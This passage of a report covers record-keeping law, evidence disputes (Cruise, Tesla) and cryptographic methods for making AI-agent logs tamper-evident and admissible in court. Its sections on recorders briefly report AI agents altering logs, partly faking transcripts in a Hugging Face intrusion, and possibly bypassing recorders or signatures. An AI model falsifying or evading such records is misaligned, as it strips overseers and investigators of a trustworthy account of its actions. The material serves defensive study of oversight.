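CrowdStrike could not see the training records that might have explained why DeepSeek's model wrote weaker code for some customers. Investigators often lack the best evidence of what people intended, because the people under suspicion hold it or nobody recorded it. No general law requires operators to record what people told an autonomous system to do. Existing record-keeping duties developed separately for trading, vehicles and AI, mainly to help regulators supervise markets and find faults.

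### Trading rules that name the person but not the reason

Finance has the strictest record-keeping duties. MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, requires high-frequency trading firms to store "accurate and time sequenced records" of all their orders, including cancellations. The technical rules under it require firms to keep these records for five years. Each order record must carry a code for the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision. Firms must also record every material change to their trading software, including who made it, who approved it and when.

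If such rules had covered Michael Coscia, a regulator could have looked up who approved the instruction to cancel a large order as soon as anyone began to fill it, but not the reason for it. MiFID II also requires firms to record phone calls and electronic messages about client orders and about trades on their own account. Those records would probably include a trader telling a colleague to leave a decoy order in the market, but might well leave out a conversation with a developer about how a program should behave, held months before the program traded.

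In 2012 the SEC ordered US exchanges to build the Consolidated Audit Trail. It records every order in American shares and listed options from origin to cancellation or execution, and brokers report to it by the next morning. Investigators can use it to compare one customer's orders across several brokers. It would have helped only partly against Mingran Wang, who split his orders between two brokerages, because he often used an account in his wife's name. The trail doesn't cover futures, which Coscia traded, and it doesn't include code or conversations.

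American brokers have a separate duty to keep business messages for at least three years. Since 2021 the SEC has fined dozens of firms for failing to keep business messages that staff sent on personal phones. Such messages are probably more useful than the audit trail for tracing intent.

### Vehicle recorders and company reports

The EU has required an event data recorder (EDR) in every new car and van since July 2024, and is phasing in the same requirement for lorries and buses until 2029. It also requires recorders for automated driving. China has required EDRs in new passenger-car models since 2022, and a national standard that took effect in January 2026 adds a recorder for automated driving. The American rule, Part 563, does not require manufacturers to fit an EDR, although nearly all new cars have one.

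These recorders capture human instructions only when someone presses a pedal or overrides the automation. That is often enough when the suspect was in the driver's seat, but it is of little use when a dispatcher chose the route or a remote employee told a robotaxi to proceed. UN Regulation 157 doesn't require the DSSAD to store either instruction. The general UN rules on automated driving, drafted in 2026, are meant to extend this kind of recorder beyond lane keeping, but a recorder inside the car can't capture what people said in the control room.

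In the United States, NHTSA gets some of its crash information from companies. Its Standing General Order, issued in 2021 and revised in June 2025, requires manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes if automated driving or driver assistance was on within 30 seconds of the impact. They have five days to report the most serious ones. The report is the company's own account of the crash and need not include anyone's instructions to the vehicle. Its value depends on the company's honesty, which was the problem in the Cruise case.

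### What the EU's AI Act requires, and when

The EU AI Act comes closer to a general logging duty, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in recruitment, education or policing. *Article 12* requires these systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their life. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the systems are working.

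Article 12 lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. For every other high-risk system, the contents depend on what is relevant to those general purposes, and nothing expressly requires a record of human instructions. If a manager told a recruitment system to favour applicants under 40, its provider could log each application and score but not the manager's instruction, and still arguably comply with Article 12.

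The Act also requires providers (roughly this report's developers) to keep logs "under their control" for at least six months, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the same minimum for deployers, or operators, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Six months is short for a case about intent, because Wang's spoofing lasted three years and a rejected applicant may not suspect discrimination until she compares experiences with others.

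None of these logging duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product. A system already on the market by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company could therefore keep selling an old model without logs for years.

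Many of the machines in earlier examples fall outside Article 12. Cars have their own safety legislation. The Omnibus moved machinery, which probably includes delivery robots, into a similar arrangement, and the European Commission must write equivalent requirements for it by August 2028. An agent like MJ Rathbun, which proposed code and wrote blog posts, is unlikely to count as high-risk.

The European Commission's *Article 73* requires providers of high-risk systems to report a serious incident within 15 days, within 10 days if somebody has died, and within 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate. Until it has told the authorities, it may not carry out "any investigation which involves altering the AI system" in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes.

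That is a sensible rule for preserving evidence, because developers naturally want to fix a dangerous fault, and the fix can destroy the only version investigators could test. But the rule covers only alterations made while investigating, so it might not have stopped OpenAI from deactivating the main model in the Hugging Face intrusion. METR was then unable to run that model.

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 73*, the reporting duty took effect on 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus did not change that date. However, the provisions that decide which systems are high-risk do not apply until the later dates, so it is doubtful whether the duty binds anyone yet. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Commission has not issued its final guidance on Article 73. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents,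 as Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* explains. That duty covers only reporting, so investigators would still have to ask for the prompts.

### What an agent's log should contain

For most AI agents, there is more advice than law on record-keeping. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, has a companion report on agents. In it, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) recommend that developers log an agent's inputs, its use of tools, the results and its reasoning, including rejected plans and the influence of retrieved material. They also want agents to carry proof of who authorised them and for what, and identify themselves as agents instead of acting under the user's name.

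They write that regulators are converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions. This overstates what the AI Act requires, since Article 12 does not mention tampering and leaves the logs' contents largely open. A Chinese safety framework they describe goes further on one point by calling for logs of user activity as well as system activity.

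Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, reviewed 89 sources and concluded that few documented deployments can reliably trace each important action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated, and let the person contest it afterwards. They propose examining every tool call separately and recording the chain of people and agents behind it, the operation, its target and details, the scope of the permission, the time and session, and the source of the information that prompted it.

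Suppose a housing association uses an agent to schedule repairs. In January it cancels a boiler repair for a tenant who has complained about the manager, and she spends two weeks without heating. A full log might contain these entries:

| What to log | Entry | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Manager asks the agent to bring January's repairs under budget | Did he ask for this cancellation? |
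| Authority | His account may postpone repairs but not cancel them | Did the agent exceed its permission? |
| Material read | Tenant's file, with his note calling her a troublemaker | Did something besides the instruction influence the agent? |
| Tool input and output | Agent requests cancellation; the system warns that the tenant is 81 | Was there a warning? |
| Approval | Manager confirms two seconds after the warning appears | Did a person see it and agree? |

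From the tool calls alone, investigators would learn little more than that the agent had cancelled the repair. If they also had the instruction, the cancellation would look like an overzealous attempt to save money. The approval changes the case again, but the manager gave it in two seconds, which is barely enough time to read a warning. If he had approved eighty other requests that day just as quickly, he was probably clicking without reading, which is careless. If he normally took half a minute, he may already have known what the screen would show. The log should store the screen he saw and how he handled other requests, because the word "approved" alone would not show which of these happened.

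Surapani and colleagues distinguish a record of who passed authority to whom from a record of where information came from and where it went. An investigator with only the first could establish that the manager's account authorised the agent, and might then blame the manager for the cancellation. The second could show that an instruction an outsider planted in an e-mail had prompted it.

Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs its requests to websites so that recipients can check where they came from. A signature would have helped Hugging Face in July 2026, when it could not tell whose agents had broken in. But an agent that can write and run its own code may be able to send unsigned requests, so a missing signature is weaker evidence of a request's origin than a signature is.

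### The cost in privacy and trade secrets

A log detailed enough to reveal intent will also contain private information, because users tell agents about illnesses, debts and disputes with their employers. Most of these users will never be involved in an investigation. Bengio and colleagues point out, in discussing Google's approach, that such logs are attractive targets for attackers, so they need separate protection.

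The conflict between keeping records and protecting users' privacy has already reached court. In May 2025 a judge hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had chosen to delete. Most of those users had written nothing related to the suit. OpenAI objected that the order overrode its promises to users. The general obligation ended in September.

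Regulators have also chosen to collect less information to protect privacy. In February 2025 the SEC exempted brokers from sending many individual customers' names, addresses and years of birth to the Consolidated Audit Trail, because a single database of every investor would be an obvious target for thieves. Investigators can still link a customer's orders through a code, then ask the broker for the name. The extra request seems worth it to keep those personal details out of the database.

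Trade secrets have proved harder to accommodate. In 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission proposed requiring automated traders to keep their source code available for inspection without a subpoena. Firms replied that the code was their most valuable property, and the regulator abandoned the plan in 2020. It can still subpoena the code, but only if it has a reason to suspect the firm. AI developers similarly worry that competitors could use their models' reasoning text to train rival models.

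One compromise would be to keep a short index of each action (the time, account and tool) for years and delete the content sooner unless an incident occurs. This protects most users. But the operator usually learns of the harm before the victim does and could let the content expire before the victim complains, so the duty to stop deleting would have to begin with the incident.

### Cruise had the footage and left out the worst part

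On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car then pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

The dispute was about what Cruise told the authorities, since nobody seriously suggested that it had wanted this to happen. By the time its staff met regulators on 3 October, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, according to a review that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Cruise's representatives planned to rely on the video to show what had happened. Poor internet connections interrupted it in some meetings, and the representatives did not mention the dragging aloud. California's motor vehicle department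 said it learned of the dragging from another agency, and on 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars.

The written reports were clearer evidence than the meetings, because a bad connection can't explain an omission in a document. Cruise's reports to NHTSA under the Standing General Order described the collision but not the dragging. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. That November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation. It paid a $500,000 criminal fine, and prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if it complied with the agreement.

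In its review, Quinn Emanuel had blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead them at the meetings. The admission concerned a written report rather than the meetings, so both accounts can be right. Still, a company's own review is a weak basis for ruling out deceit, even when the company publishes it.

Cruise's false report shows that the company intended to influence an investigation, but it does not show that the crash was deliberate. The car had recorded the dragging and Cruise had the footage, so a better recorder would not have prevented the problem. Regulators needed the right to collect the footage themselves.

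### Benavides v. Tesla and the data in the wreck

In the Tesla case, the company said it could not find the data. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV.

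After a serious crash, a Tesla normally sends the company a package of data called a collision snapshot. The plaintiffs asked for the snapshot from the crash in their case, and Tesla said it didn't have it. Their lawyers then took a copy of the data on the car's Autopilot computer to a hacker known as greentheonly, who specialised in damaged Teslas. Within minutes, he found the snapshot data, marked for deletion, and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot moments after the crash, according to a *Washington Post* report quoted in FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in 243m ruling* (2025).

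Software often deletes its local copy of a file after sending it, so a file can be marked for deletion without anyone having wanted to hide it. That would not explain why Tesla failed to find its own copy. An order from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) describes how Tesla says it files snapshots. Its system indexes each package by the identity number of the car's Autopilot computer, splits it into separate files, and stores those under a number for the trip. Staff who searched with the wrong number could miss an existing file by mistake. When a company claims that data doesn't exist, an investigator should therefore ask exactly what it searched for and repeat the search.

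Tesla later said in court that it did have the data. The judge found too little evidence that Tesla had withheld it on purpose but ordered the company to pay for retrieving it, according to Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*. Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* reported that at the trial in July 2025, a Tesla software engineer could not explain how the data had been deleted or moved.

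The jury found Tesla 33% responsible, making the company's share of the damages about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Florida allows punitive damages for gross negligence as well as intentional misconduct, so the award does not mean that the jury thought Tesla intended to hurt anyone. Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

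Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida and two neighbouring states, where the case was still pending in August 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) describes a brief arguing that the court should throw out the verdict because it would oblige carmakers to adopt non-standard features and because the punitive award is excessive. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, wants the judgment reversed or the punitive damages cut to three times the compensatory damages (Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). These arguments are about liability and money, so the court may say little about the missing data.

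If no one had kept the car's computer, the plaintiffs could not have proved that the data existed. Insurers usually write off a wrecked car and dispose of it. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025), the lawyer Mike Nelson advises owners to ask their insurer to hold the car until they know what happened. The advice also applies to victims, who may have to seek a court order to preserve a car they don't own.

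### When a court may assume the worst

An adverse inference is a conclusion a court draws against someone because evidence they should have produced is missing. In the English case *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith would not produce the main stone, so the judge told the jury to assume it was the finest that would have fitted the setting.

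Missing records are stronger evidence of intent when innocent operators rarely lose theirs. Suppose logs are missing in 60% of cases where the operator meant the harm and in 20% of cases where the operator did not. A missing log then triples the odds of intent. If the other evidence put the probability of intent at 20%, the missing log raises it to about 43%, which is still not enough for a civil claim. If the software deletes everyone's logs after six months, a log missing for that reason is not evidence either way.

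In American federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the civil procedure rules has governed the loss of electronic data since December 2015. It applies when data is lost because someone who was in a lawsuit, or should have expected one, failed to take reasonable steps to keep it, and the data cannot be restored or replaced. The court can then order whatever is needed to repair the harm to the other side's case. It can tell the jury to presume that the data was unfavourable to the party that lost it, or decide the case outright, only if that party acted with "intent to deprive" its opponent of the data.

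In an early case under the rule, a firm called Stevens Creek had discarded its old messages when it changed e-mail provider during a dispute with Chrysler. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2016) granted Chrysler's motion for sanctions but not the remedy Chrysler had requested. The court noted that the drafters of the new rule meant to reject earlier decisions that had allowed adverse inferences for mere negligence.

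Under the rule, a victim who needs the logs to prove that an operator meant the harm may first have to prove that the operator meant to lose the logs. That evidence is usually circumstantial too, such as automatic deletion that began the day after a complaint, or a company having kept every log except those from the week in question. If the victim recovers the data, as the plaintiffs did in *Benavides*, the case for an adverse inference largely disappears, but the data is normally more useful than the inference would have been.

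Courts can also punish a party that has the evidence and delays handing it over. In another Florida case over a death, a state judge ordered Tesla to produce documents in September and November 2023. Tesla delivered 123,000 pages of reports, photographs, videos and test documents on 25 July 2025. In October the judge found that it had acted "willfully or with contumacious and deliberate disregard" of the orders (CleanTechnica (2025)). flyingpenguin's *Liar, Liar, Underbody on Fire*, a blog post strongly hostile to Tesla, reports that a second judge, apparently in the same case, later recommended an adverse instruction to the jury. Tesla denied withholding anything intentionally and blamed copying errors and misunderstandings.

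In a criminal trial, prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt even when records are missing. But they can present deliberate destruction of records as evidence of a guilty mind, and charge it as a separate crime. The federal law used against Cruise covers destroying records as well as falsifying them, with a maximum sentence of 20 years for an individual. An operator accused of causing an injury on purpose may therefore go to prison for deleting the logs even if nobody can prove what was in them.

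### Presumptions under the EU's Product Liability Directive

European courts have traditionally given claimants fewer ways to obtain an opponent's documents than American courts have. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive addresses this for people injured by defective products, and its definition of a product now expressly includes software. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

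Suppose a delivery robot injures a woman and she sues its manufacturer. Under Article 9, she must first present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the robot's logs. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who sees them. The manufacturer can also ask for relevant evidence from her.

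If the manufacturer does not comply, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the robot was defective. She still has to show that the defect caused her injury, but the court presumes that too if the injury is of a kind the defect typically causes. If the manufacturer hands over logs too complex for her to prove her case with, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both, provided she shows that they are likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

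The Directive also strengthens the logging duties. A court must presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The Directive's recitals, which explain its aims, give the example of a product that lacks legally required logging. Once Article 12 of the AI Act applies, a manufacturer could therefore lose a case because its product doesn't keep the required logs.

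These presumptions concern the product, not anyone's state of mind. If a dispatcher used a non-defective robot to injure an enemy, and the manufacturer lost the logs, a court might presume a defect and make the manufacturer pay for harm the dispatcher caused deliberately. That gives manufacturers a good reason to keep logs that show who gave the orders. The Directive contains no similar provisions for claims that an operator was careless or malicious. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive with disclosure rules and presumptions for fault-based claims, but withdrew it in 2025.

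## How can a record be shown to be unaltered?

Whoever stores a log can usually edit it, and in a case about intent, that person is often the suspect. Outsiders may be able to edit it too. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most AI agents write to a simple log file that a malicious add-on can overwrite. Cryptographers have worked on this problem since at least 1991. Their methods can make changes to a record detectable but can't prevent them.

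### Chaining entries together

A cryptographic hash function turns any piece of data into a short code called a hash. The common function SHA-256 produces 64 characters whether the input is one word or a whole film. The same input always gives the same hash, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody has publicly shown a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

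In a hash chain, each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it:

h(i) = H(entry(i), h(i−1))

H is the hash function, entry(i) is the text of entry i, and h(i−1) is the previous hash. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses a fixed starting value, such as a row of zeros.

Take the housing association whose agent cancelled an elderly tenant's boiler repair. Suppose the manager later changes the second of these log entries to "No warning". The hashes are invented and much shorter than real ones.

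| Entry | Original text | Hash stored in the log | Hash recalculated after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manager asks for January's repairs to come in under budget | 7a3f | 7a3f |
| 2 | System warns that the tenant is 81 | c418 | 09be |
| 3 | Manager confirms the cancellation | e65d | 3b72 |

An investigator who recalculates the second hash gets 09be, but the log contains c418. The manager could replace c418 with 09be. The third entry would then fail the check, even though he never changed its text, because its hash depends on the second hash.

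To hide the edit, he has to recalculate every hash from the second entry onwards. If he holds the whole log, a computer can do this in moments, and the new chain will be consistent. A hash chain therefore does not protect against an owner who can rewrite all of it.

### Putting a hash out of the owner's reach

The remedy is to give someone else a copy of the latest hash, which is called anchoring. If the housing association had sent e65d to an outside auditor that evening, the manager could still have rewritten the log, but his version would have ended in 3b72, which wouldn't match the auditor's copy. The auditor doesn't need to see the log until there is a dispute.

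Printing a hash in a newspaper can replace the auditor. *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Decentralized Thoughts, 2020) describes a company called Surety, which has run a hash chain since 1995 and prints its current hash in the *New York Times*. To rewrite the chain unnoticed, Surety would have to alter every surviving copy of the newspaper.

A trusted timestamp is quicker. The log's owner sends a hash of the record to a timestamping service, which adds the time and signs the result with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature, but only the service can produce it. The signature proves that the record existed by that time, if the service is honest and has kept its key safe.

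A dishonest owner might keep two versions of a log from the start and show one to a regulator and the other to an insurer. Each version would pass every check if examined alone. The regulator and the insurer could discover this by comparing hashes, but they may not know about each other. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) adopts a defence in which several independent witnesses countersign each new hash before anyone relies on it.

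Some systems anchor their hashes on a public blockchain instead. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) concludes that a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler if both sides have agreed in advance to trust it. A blockchain is more useful when they have not, which will often be the case after an accident. A pedestrian hit by a delivery robot, for example, will not have agreed on a timestamping service with the robot's operator. She would still need the log itself, since the blockchain holds only hashes.

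Anchoring also leaves a gap, because the owner can freely rewrite anything recorded since the last anchor. If an agent takes one action a second and the system anchors every 100 actions, the gap can reach 100 seconds. The owner can delay the next anchor to gain more time, so somebody has to watch for late ones.

### Changing the key after every entry

An intruder who takes over a computer at noon may want to erase the evidence of how he got in that morning. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a log that he cannot erase this evidence from without being detected, a property called forward integrity. *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (Bellare and Yee, 2001), first written in 1998, also applies the idea to audit logs.

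The logging computer starts with a secret key and gives a copy to a trusted machine elsewhere. It uses the key to calculate the first entry's authentication code, which nobody can forge without the key. It then hashes the key to make the next key, permanently erases the old one, and repeats the process for each later entry.

Hashing works in only one direction. An intruder who breaks in at noon finds the noon key and can calculate every later key, but he can't recover the morning's keys, so he can't forge replacements for the morning's entries. The trusted machine can check all the morning's entries because it still has the first key.

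The intruder can delete the morning's entries, but the trusted machine will detect the gap when it next checks the log. Schneier and Kelsey point out that no cryptographic method can prevent deletion, and that preventing it takes something like a paper printout or a disc that can be written only once. No method can protect entries made after noon either, because the intruder then controls what the computer records. How often the logging computer should contact the trusted machine therefore depends on how often the owner expects a break-in.

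This design is much weaker against an operator than against an intruder. An operator who also runs the trusted machine, or who secretly kept the first key, can recreate every later key and forge the whole log. The trusted machine should therefore belong to someone else.

### Proving one entry in a million

Checking a hash chain is slow because the investigator has to go through every entry between the one in question and a hash they trust. This can also expose private information about people unconnected to the case. A Merkle tree avoids both problems.

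Suppose a log has eight entries. The computer hashes each entry, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four hashes. It repeats this to get two hashes, then one, called the root, which the owner anchors.

To prove that the third entry is genuine, the owner supplies the entry and three hashes: one for the fourth entry, one for the first and second entries together, and one for the fifth to eighth. The investigator combines them in order and checks that the result matches the root, without needing to see the other seven entries.

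Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A log of eight entries needs a proof of three hashes, because 2³ = 8, and a log of a million needs 20, because 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so the proof for a million entries is 640 bytes.

In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) adapted the Merkle tree for logs that keep growing. Their version can also prove that today's log still contains everything that was in last week's. In a log of 80 million events, their prototype needed about 3 kilobytes of data to prove that any one event was present, whereas a classic hash chain might have needed 800 megabytes.

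Short proofs let an owner reveal only the entries that help him. Crosby and Wallach deal with this by labelling entries as the system records them. A bank could label each payment with its amount, and each branch of the tree would store the largest amount within it. An investigator could then ask for every payment above £10,000 and verify that the list was complete. The same method lets an owner delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that he deleted nothing else, which would help operators who must limit how long they keep users' private data. But the owner has to choose the labels before the log begins, without knowing what a future case will be about.

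All these methods depend on somebody checking. As Crosby and Wallach warn, an owner who knows that nobody will audit a particular hash can tamper with the entries it covers.

### Recorders built for AI agents

Several systems from 2026 apply these techniques to AI agents. Agent Flight Recorder, by Bindschaedler and colleagues, records each action an agent proposes, which safety rules checked it, who approved it, what ran, and what changed as a result. It chains the entries, groups them into Merkle trees of 100, and anchors a hash for each group on a blockchain.

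They tested it on a simulated log of 10,000 events, tampering with the log at ten different positions. They also tested simpler versions to see what each layer added. The table gives the share of tampering attempts each version detected.

| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | Chain, trees and anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
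| Deleting an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeping a second version | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed changes to the last entry because, in this design, each entry stores the hash of the one before it, and no later entry stores the hash of the last. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports a similar weakness in its log, which caught edited entries but not the removal of entries from the end, because nothing recorded how long the log should be. These gaps matter because someone covering up an incident will often want to change the most recent entries.

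The Merkle trees closed that gap in the test, but the 10,000 events filled exactly 100 groups, so even the last entry was in a completed tree. In a log that is still growing, up to 99 of the newest entries would not yet be in one.

The full system took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes to record a typical event, compared with about 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. About one event in a hundred took much longer, around 30 milliseconds, because the recorder had to prepare a blockchain transaction. Anchoring 100,000 events would cost an estimated $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Most of the tests used simulated agents, but a replay of 38 real actions by a coding agent showed a similar pattern of delays.

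The structured format also made the log easier to search. In a simulated prompt injection, a keyword search of the plain log for a particular safety check returned 79 matches, only one of them correct. A search of the structured log returned only the correct one. The researchers wrote both the incident and the questions, so this doesn't show how well real investigators would do.

The extra computing time is unlikely to be a good excuse for leaving a log unprotected. *AuditWeave* (2026) found that protecting a record against tampering took 93 times as long as plain recording, but its system could still handle about 44,600 events a second on one processor core. An agent usually takes far longer to decide on an action than this system takes to record an event. Even so, when Seyedkazemi Ardebili checked the documentation of eleven widely used tools for recording agents' activity in June 2026,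 none offered cryptographic protection against changes to stored records.

Seyedkazemi Ardebili's system, NovaFabric, signs and timestamps the record of a whole agent session. In tests, it rejected all three kinds of tampering tried. It captured every expected call to a model or through a standard tool connection. But on average it captured only about 65% of all the evidence expected from the test scenarios, because it doesn't yet record some kinds of event. If its storage fills up, it drops events rather than delay the agent.

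Neither system is designed to record what happens inside the model, and Agent Flight Recorder deliberately leaves out the agent's reasoning text. Bindschaedler and colleagues have practical reasons for leaving it out, including privacy and model providers' contracts, but its absence would be a serious loss in a case about motive, such as the Hugging Face intrusion.

### An unaltered record can still be false

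A sealed log proves that nobody has changed an entry since the system sealed it, but not that the entry was true. If the housing association's software records "manager read the warning" whenever the warning appears on his screen, a hash chain will preserve that entry even if he was out of the room. Anyone who holds the signing key can also sign an invented record, and Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges that no later check would detect it.

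An AI agent can itself put false information in a record. METR and Redwood found that agents had partly faked roughly 7% of the transcripts from the Hugging Face case. Sealing those transcripts afterwards would only have prevented anyone from correcting the false parts.

A sealed log may also be incomplete. If an agent bypasses the recorder, the chain will have no gap, because the missing action was never part of it. An operator can produce the same result by switching the recorder off for an hour, although regular anchors would make a long pause noticeable. An investigator should therefore compare the log with records made elsewhere, such as bank statements or the victim's server logs, and look for actions missing from the log.

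### Keeping the recorder independent

The best protection against both problems is a recorder that neither the system nor its operator controls. In the Hugging Face case, the agents changed some logs, but METR did not see them alter the authoritative record from which its transcripts came. OpenAI still controlled that record, so even if the agents could not reach it, the record alone could not rule out tampering by the operator.

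*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) compares an agent's signed log to a logbook written by an aircraft's own crew. The log may be accurate, but "the witness is also the suspect". A flight recorder is more trustworthy because its manufacturer seals it and an independent investigator opens it.

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) found that existing logging methods mainly collect data from inside the environment where the agent runs. Some observe the agent from outside, for example by monitoring its network traffic from the operating system. That makes the record harder for the agent to falsify, but investigators then have to work out which agent, and which of its tasks, caused each event. According to Surapani and colleagues, the US standards agency NIST has called for logs that resist tampering by agents.

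Moving the recorder to the operating system does little to stop an operator who owns the computer from altering the record. Seyedkazemi Ardebili describes an alternative in which the service that receives an agent's request signs a receipt and publishes it, encrypted, to a log that independent witnesses countersign. If an agent told a bank to move money, the bank's receipt would survive even if the operator altered or deleted its own records. However, a receipt can't show what the operator had asked the agent to do.

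Sokolov proposes using a security chip in the operator's computer. When the computer starts, the chip stores hashes of the software that loads, ideally including the AI model. The chip then signs those hashes together with a hash of the agent's action, so an independent checker can tell whether the approved model was running. In a small test, the method accepted a genuine record and flagged a swapped model, a reused signature, and a forged action. The test used a simulated chip and a stand-in for the model, so it shows that the steps work together but not that they would withstand a real attack. People would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

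The keeper of an independent recorder doesn't need access to everything in it. Agent Flight Recorder can encrypt each event with a separate key, so that an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can read only those three. But the operator holds the keys and could withhold them. An outside party could hold them instead and release them only on a court's order.

### From a seized device to a matching copy

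Investigators also have to protect the evidence from their own mistakes. The chain of custody is the documented history of who held a piece of evidence, when, and what they did with it. Without one, a defendant can plausibly suggest that someone altered the data after the police took it.

Suppose police seize a delivery robot that has injured someone. An officer photographs it, notes its serial number and condition, and cuts off its network connection so that nobody can update or wipe it remotely. Deciding whether to switch it off is harder, because switching it off may erase data in its working memory, but if it stays on, its software may overwrite older files.

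An examiner then connects the robot's storage to a write blocker, a device that allows reading but not writing. The examiner copies every bit, including space marked as free, where deleted files may survive. This can be important, as in the Florida Tesla case, where the crash data was still on the car's computer but marked for deletion.

The examiner hashes both the original and the copy. If the hashes match, the copy is exact. She records the hash, locks the original away, and works only on copies. Everyone who takes the device or a copy signs for it, and a defence expert can hash the copy again months later to check that it hasn't changed.

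A hash mismatch can occur without tampering. Solid-state drives can reorganise their contents whenever they have power, and examiners can read some devices only by running the devices' own software, which may write new data. The examiner should record such changes as they happen and hash important files separately, so that a harmless change elsewhere on the drive doesn't cast doubt on them.

Matching hashes also show only that the data has not changed since the examiner made the first hash. If the robot spent a week in its operator's depot before the police collected it, the hashes cannot show whether anyone altered the data during that week. If the robot had lodged a hash of its log with an outside party at the time of the collision, investigators could use that hash to check whether the log was changed in the depot.

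The records of many AI agents are on a company's servers, so investigators have no device to seize and the company exports the records itself. Investigators should hash the files on arrival and record who ran the export. They should also ask the company for a hash of the exact model, prompts and settings, so they can confirm that any later rerun uses the same version.

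## How do courts weigh machine evidence of a state of mind?

A matching hash shows that a log has not changed since the examiner copied it. Before a jury can consider the log, a judge has to admit it, and the rules for admitting evidence depend on what it is and who presents it. Suppose prosecutors in an American federal court accuse the dispatcher of sending a delivery robot to injure a woman he had quarrelled with. They have the robot's log, a simulation of the collision, and an angry message from his phone.

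### Getting the log admitted

To authenticate the robot's log under Federal Rule of Evidence 901, the prosecutors need only enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what they say it is. They can, for example, show that the system that made the log produces accurate results. Since December 2017, prosecutors have often been able to submit a written certificate from a qualified person instead of calling a witness. Rule 902(13) allows this for records that an electronic system generates, such as the log. Rule 902(14) allows it for data copied from a device, where the qualified person normally verifies the copy by comparing its hash with the original's.

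The certificate establishes only authenticity. It "does not preclude an objection that the information produced is unreliable", according to the drafters' note to Rule 902(13). If the robot's clock was ten minutes slow, a certified log will still give the wrong time for the collision.

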